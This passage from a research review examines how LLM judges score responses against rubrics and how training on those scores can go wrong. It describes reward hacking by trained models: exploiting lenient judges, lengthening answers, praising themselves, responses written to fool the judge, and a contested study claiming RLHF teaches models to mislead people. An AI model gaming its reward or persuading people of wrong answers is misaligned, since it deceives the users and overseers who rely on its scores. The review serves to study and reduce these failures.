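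Separate requests may also produce more false alarms. *Curse of Knowledge* tested judges on role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults. Judges that applied all the criteria at once never reported more than about 15 faults. Judging one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. Park and colleagues found that human raters also report faults that don't exist. A developer who switches to separate requests should therefore include some flawless responses to see how many errors the judge reports in them.

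It is less clear how much separate requests matter for accuracy. *Autorubric* tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial conversations, some of them deliberately natural in style but factually wrong. The judge's verdicts on factual accuracy matched the reference labels 87% of the time, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.64. These figures imply that if the more common verdict was equally frequent among the judge's verdicts and the labels, always giving that verdict would have matched about 76% of the labels. The 87% doesn't show whether the judge missed more errors in natural-sounding responses, and the test didn't compare separate requests with joint ones.

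*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested language models both with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, from seven benchmarks with human ratings. The main aim was to compare them with two decision models, and the conclusions were the same for both methods. With either, the language models were significantly more accurate than each decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

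This is compatible with the evidence of interference. Suppose that 12 out of 100 verdicts change when a judge receives the whole rubric, six from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but those 12 verdicts depend on which other criteria were in the request. Such changes may hardly matter for ranking systems over thousands of responses, but they matter more to someone who relies on the verdict about a particular response. The comparison also did not vary tone, so it cannot show whether separate requests make a judge more or less sensitive to confident wording.

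According to the same paper, judging each criterion in a separate request multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less. Putting the whole rubric in one request therefore saves less money than a developer might expect.

### Changing or adding judges

The number of errors reported also depends on which model judges the responses. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, although all 12 judges agreed with human rankings to a similar extent. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points on average. A developer who updates the judge between testing a cautious model and a confident one could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of style. Scoring the same responses with both versions would reveal the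 shift.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times and took the majority vote. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because its errors were highly correlated between votes (above 0.94). Mixing models from different companies helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. In one test of *Autorubric*, a panel of three judges from different model families matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time, while its best member alone matched them 60.4% of the time.

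Current judges share many of their errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the mistakes that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently. The three language models repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. On the criteria with graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human raters. Agreement between model judges is therefore weak evidence that a response is free of errors.

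## Training a model on criterion scores

When raters only evaluate a model, a mistake in applying a rubric distorts the scores of existing responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that during training, the same mistake gives the model an incentive to write differently. If the judge overlooks errors in confident text, training rewards a confident tone.

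The usual training method in this area, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can turn a very small bias into a strong incentive. For each request, the language model writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16, and a judge scores them. GRPO then converts each reward R into an advantage,

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

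Suppose a model writes 16 equally good responses, eight confident and eight hedged, and the judge gives the confident ones 0.51 and the hedged ones 0.50. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the judge's bias were 0.20 instead of 0.01. Real differences in quality usually dilute a small bias, but they raise the scores of confident responses on some requests and hedged responses on others, while the bias always raises the scores of confident ones. If each training step raised the odds of a confident tone by 1%, 475 steps would turn even odds into 113 to 1.

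### Early evidence that training makes models more assertive

The overall scores that Hosking and colleagues collected correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). A developer who trains a model on such scores could therefore unintentionally make its language more assertive and complex.

Hosking and colleagues also found that, at equal average quality, Llama 2 13B's responses were more assertive on average than Command 52B's. Llama 2's developers had used RLHF, repeatedly scoring new responses from the model as it trained, while Command's developers had fine-tuned it on preference scores. The researchers call the difference preliminary evidence that RLHF increased Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

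The comparison can't establish a cause, because the two models come from different companies and differ in size, data and earlier training. The researchers acknowledge that the training details are not comparable and suggest repeating the test with equivalent base models. Both models had also learned from human preferences in some form, so neither shows how a model without that feedback would behave. Llama 2 wasn't always confident. When given no style instruction, it responded to the question about sloe gin by warning that making it might be illegal or harmful. Two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

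*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) comes closer to such a test, because it counted hedges and boosters in models at different stages of training. Base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, but models trained with RLHF used more boosters. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with boosters 0.82 and statements with hedges −1.86. People also slightly preferred plain text to text with boosters.

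EMBER's judges mostly did the same, penalising hedges without rewarding boosters. Training on such scores should therefore mainly remove hedges, and a model that writes "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" would do better than one that adds "without doubt". A developer who counted only boosters would miss most of this change.

Reward models also respond to confidence unrelated to accuracy. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added random confidence scores to responses and found that every reward model it tested preferred responses with high confidence scores. However, the models gave overall rewards, not scores on separate criteria.

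### Whether people accept more wrong answers after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions or programming problems. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

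The researchers also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. These models became more accurate, but people approved of their answers only slightly more often, or less often. On the reading questions, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure. The researchers conclude that the flawed reward had taught the other models to persuade people of wrong answers.

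However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original study's code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and could explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a post with the same title, they say they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The reported increases are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and they don't show whether a confident tone contributed to it.

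### When the judge applies a criterion wrongly

Training on a rubric can go wrong in two ways. The judge may wrongly decide that a response meets a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even correct verdicts reward worse responses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

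The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer medical and science questions. The judge during training was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the three models before training | New credits that all three rejected |
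|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited only 10.3% of all the medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with the error rate among the new credits it gave during training, but that rate rose from 39% to 65%, which shows that training increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. By the three models' verdicts, the trained model's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 at step 450, even though the scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

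GPT-5.4 helped sort 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36%, the judge had accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 35%, it had credited something the response only implied or left out, and in 29%, it had accepted something related but not specific enough. None of these causes involves tone, but the method could not have identified confident wording as a cause because the researchers had told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each failure.

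### When the rubric leaves something out

Using a better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had three models compare the original model's responses with those of the model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's medical scores. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

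The published counts give slightly different percentages because they leave out prompts where either comparison ended in a tie. The table also shows results for HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians.

| Result | Rubrics like those in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without a tie | 432 | 718 |
| Trained model preferred with the rubric | 373 (86%) | 487 (68%) |
| Original model preferred without the rubric | 355 (82%) | 407 (57%) |
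| Both of these on the same prompt | 304 (70%) | 237 (33%) |

The disagreement was much less common on HealthBench, perhaps because its rubrics are more balanced. In the rubrics that resembled those used in training, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a particular fact or a safety disclaimer, and only 3.6% was for containing no false statements. On HealthBench, these shares were 76.1% and 7.8%.

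A model can score higher under such rubrics by writing longer responses. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On scales from 1 to 7, the judges without rubrics rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness, 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

The lower score for factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the model's claims were false. The scale was based on the number of false claims, so a longer response could score worse with the same error rate. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria that called for including something tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). At the same error rate, the reader of a longer response still gets more false statements.

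This decline did not appear in the criteria directly about correctness, which the model met slightly more often after training (39.1%, up from 36.2%). On HealthBench, too, the rate rose from 68.5% to 73.2% while the separate rating of factual correctness fell by 0.42 points. Only some rubrics include such criteria, so the two measures cover different prompts. The judges with rubrics also answered every criterion in a rubric in one request, which can change individual verdicts, while the judges without rubrics had instructions to count specific false claims.

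These results suggest that asking narrow questions doesn't make criterion scores safe to train on, because every verdict can be right while the total still rewards a worse response. But they don't show that holistic scores are safer. The judges without rubrics also rated five qualities before giving an overall score, and had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness. The comparison was between a long, incomplete list of specific criteria and a short list of general ones. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not train a model on holistic scores, and doing so could have led to the same faults or worse ones.

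The evidence also depends heavily on the three judges. Their verdicts on individual criteria agreed fairly well with those of medical and science experts, but the paper reports no such comparison for their overall preferences. The researchers trained only one model per configuration, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

### When the judge has a known bias towards a style

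A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding one known bias at a time. Their reward was

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge, and b is 1 if the response has a chosen style feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response by the model itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one of general instructions and one from HealthBench.

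In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. This sometimes made the model worse. On HealthBench, the model rewarded for praising itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the original model and 47.4 for the model trained without an added bias. But the bonus was very large, given that the researchers counted a clean score above 0.5 as a success. A real judge's bias toward a confident tone is probably much smaller, so these experiments don't show how much harm it would do.

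The model began exploiting the bias at step 68 in the earliest case and step 478 in the latest. It tended to start sooner when the style feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. In the two cases where the model never exploited the bias, the researchers suspect that it rarely produced the feature to begin with. I expect training to exploit a bias towards assertiveness fairly early, because models already vary in how much they hedge and Hosking and colleagues' raters tended to find good responses more assertive. However, six cases are limited evidence.

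Neither this experiment nor the other studies of rubric training described here measured assertiveness itself. The feature that Wang, Hao and colleagues call tone consisted of phrases of blessing, and a model can praise its own answer without removing hedges such as "perhaps". The evidence on hedges and boosters comes from models trained on overall preferences. The claim that training on criterion scores makes models more assertive is therefore still an inference. Researchers could test it without much work by counting hedges and boosters in responses saved at different stages of rubric training and checking the same responses for factual errors.

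### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

Using GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini reduced the number of wrong credits to about a seventh. It also reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. But some of the new credits were still wrong throughout training, and the judges without rubrics still preferred the original model.

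A developer can also stop training before the damage becomes serious, but the training judge's score keeps rising and so doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. The model writes responses with access to the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without it. When this gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the three reference models' scores peaked.

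### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose another remedy in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, they leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria, so that the model can't rely on any one criterion being present. They score every response to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between responses fair.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately scored the models on two tests not used in training. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model, Qwen3-8B. The last column is the average share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected.

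| Test | Criteria left out | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, because on both tests the best score without dropout was higher than the later average with dropout. But a developer can find the peak only by measuring quality during training, which requires a stronger judge or a signal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

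Leaving out similar criteria together worked better than leaving them out independently, because a near-duplicate that remained could keep rewarding the same behaviour. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the responses. This averaged 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard, which was worse than using the full rubric unchanged.

Dropout probably discourages a confident tone much less than it discourages shortcuts for satisfying a single criterion. A shortcut earns nothing when its criterion is dropped, but if a confident tone makes the judge more lenient on every criterion, it still raises the scores on those that remain.

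### Checks that tone cannot influence

A computer program can check some criteria without judging the response. In the method Yu and colleagues tested on questions about images, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the known answer. The language model sees neither the known answer nor the image, so it can't copy the right value from them when the response doesn't contain it. Another judge, which also doesn't see the image, scores the remaining criteria.

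The researchers tested their scoring model on 1,000 ordinary responses and on 250 of each kind of faulty response. The table shows the model's accuracy on the ordinary responses and how often it gave undeserved credit to three kinds of faulty ones.

| Setting | Accuracy, ordinary | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, plausible but wrong | Undeserved credit, written to fool the judge |
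|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Without the program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| With the image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| With unlimited exposure | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was almost the same in every setting, so testing only those would not have shown the benefit of these precautions. The reductions in undeserved credit are modest, but they can still matter because training can reward the same mistake thousands of times. Models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models whose reward came only from checking the final answer. The two methods differed in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the program or of hiding information.

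Yu and colleagues did not vary tone, but a program that receives only the extracted date, "1859", can't be affected by the words "without doubt". The model that extracts the date still processes those words, although it only has to copy the date without judging whether it is right. This method works only for criteria with a known answer in a fixed form, which excludes much of what people ask language models to write.

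For judgments that need a person or a model judge, *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests comparing responses that are equally assertive, so that preferences would depend more on qualities such as factual accuracy. There are no results yet from a model trained this way.

A developer can also prevent good formatting from offsetting a false statement. Yu and colleagues mark some criteria as essential, and a response that fails any of these gets no reward. If accuracy were essential in the Suez example, the response would get 0 if the rater caught the false date and 1 if the rater missed it, instead of 0.5 and 1. This increases the penalty for a false statement that the judge notices, but it also doubles what the model gains when a confident tone makes the judge miss it. Accuracy should therefore be an essential criterion only if the judge has a reliable way to check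 it.
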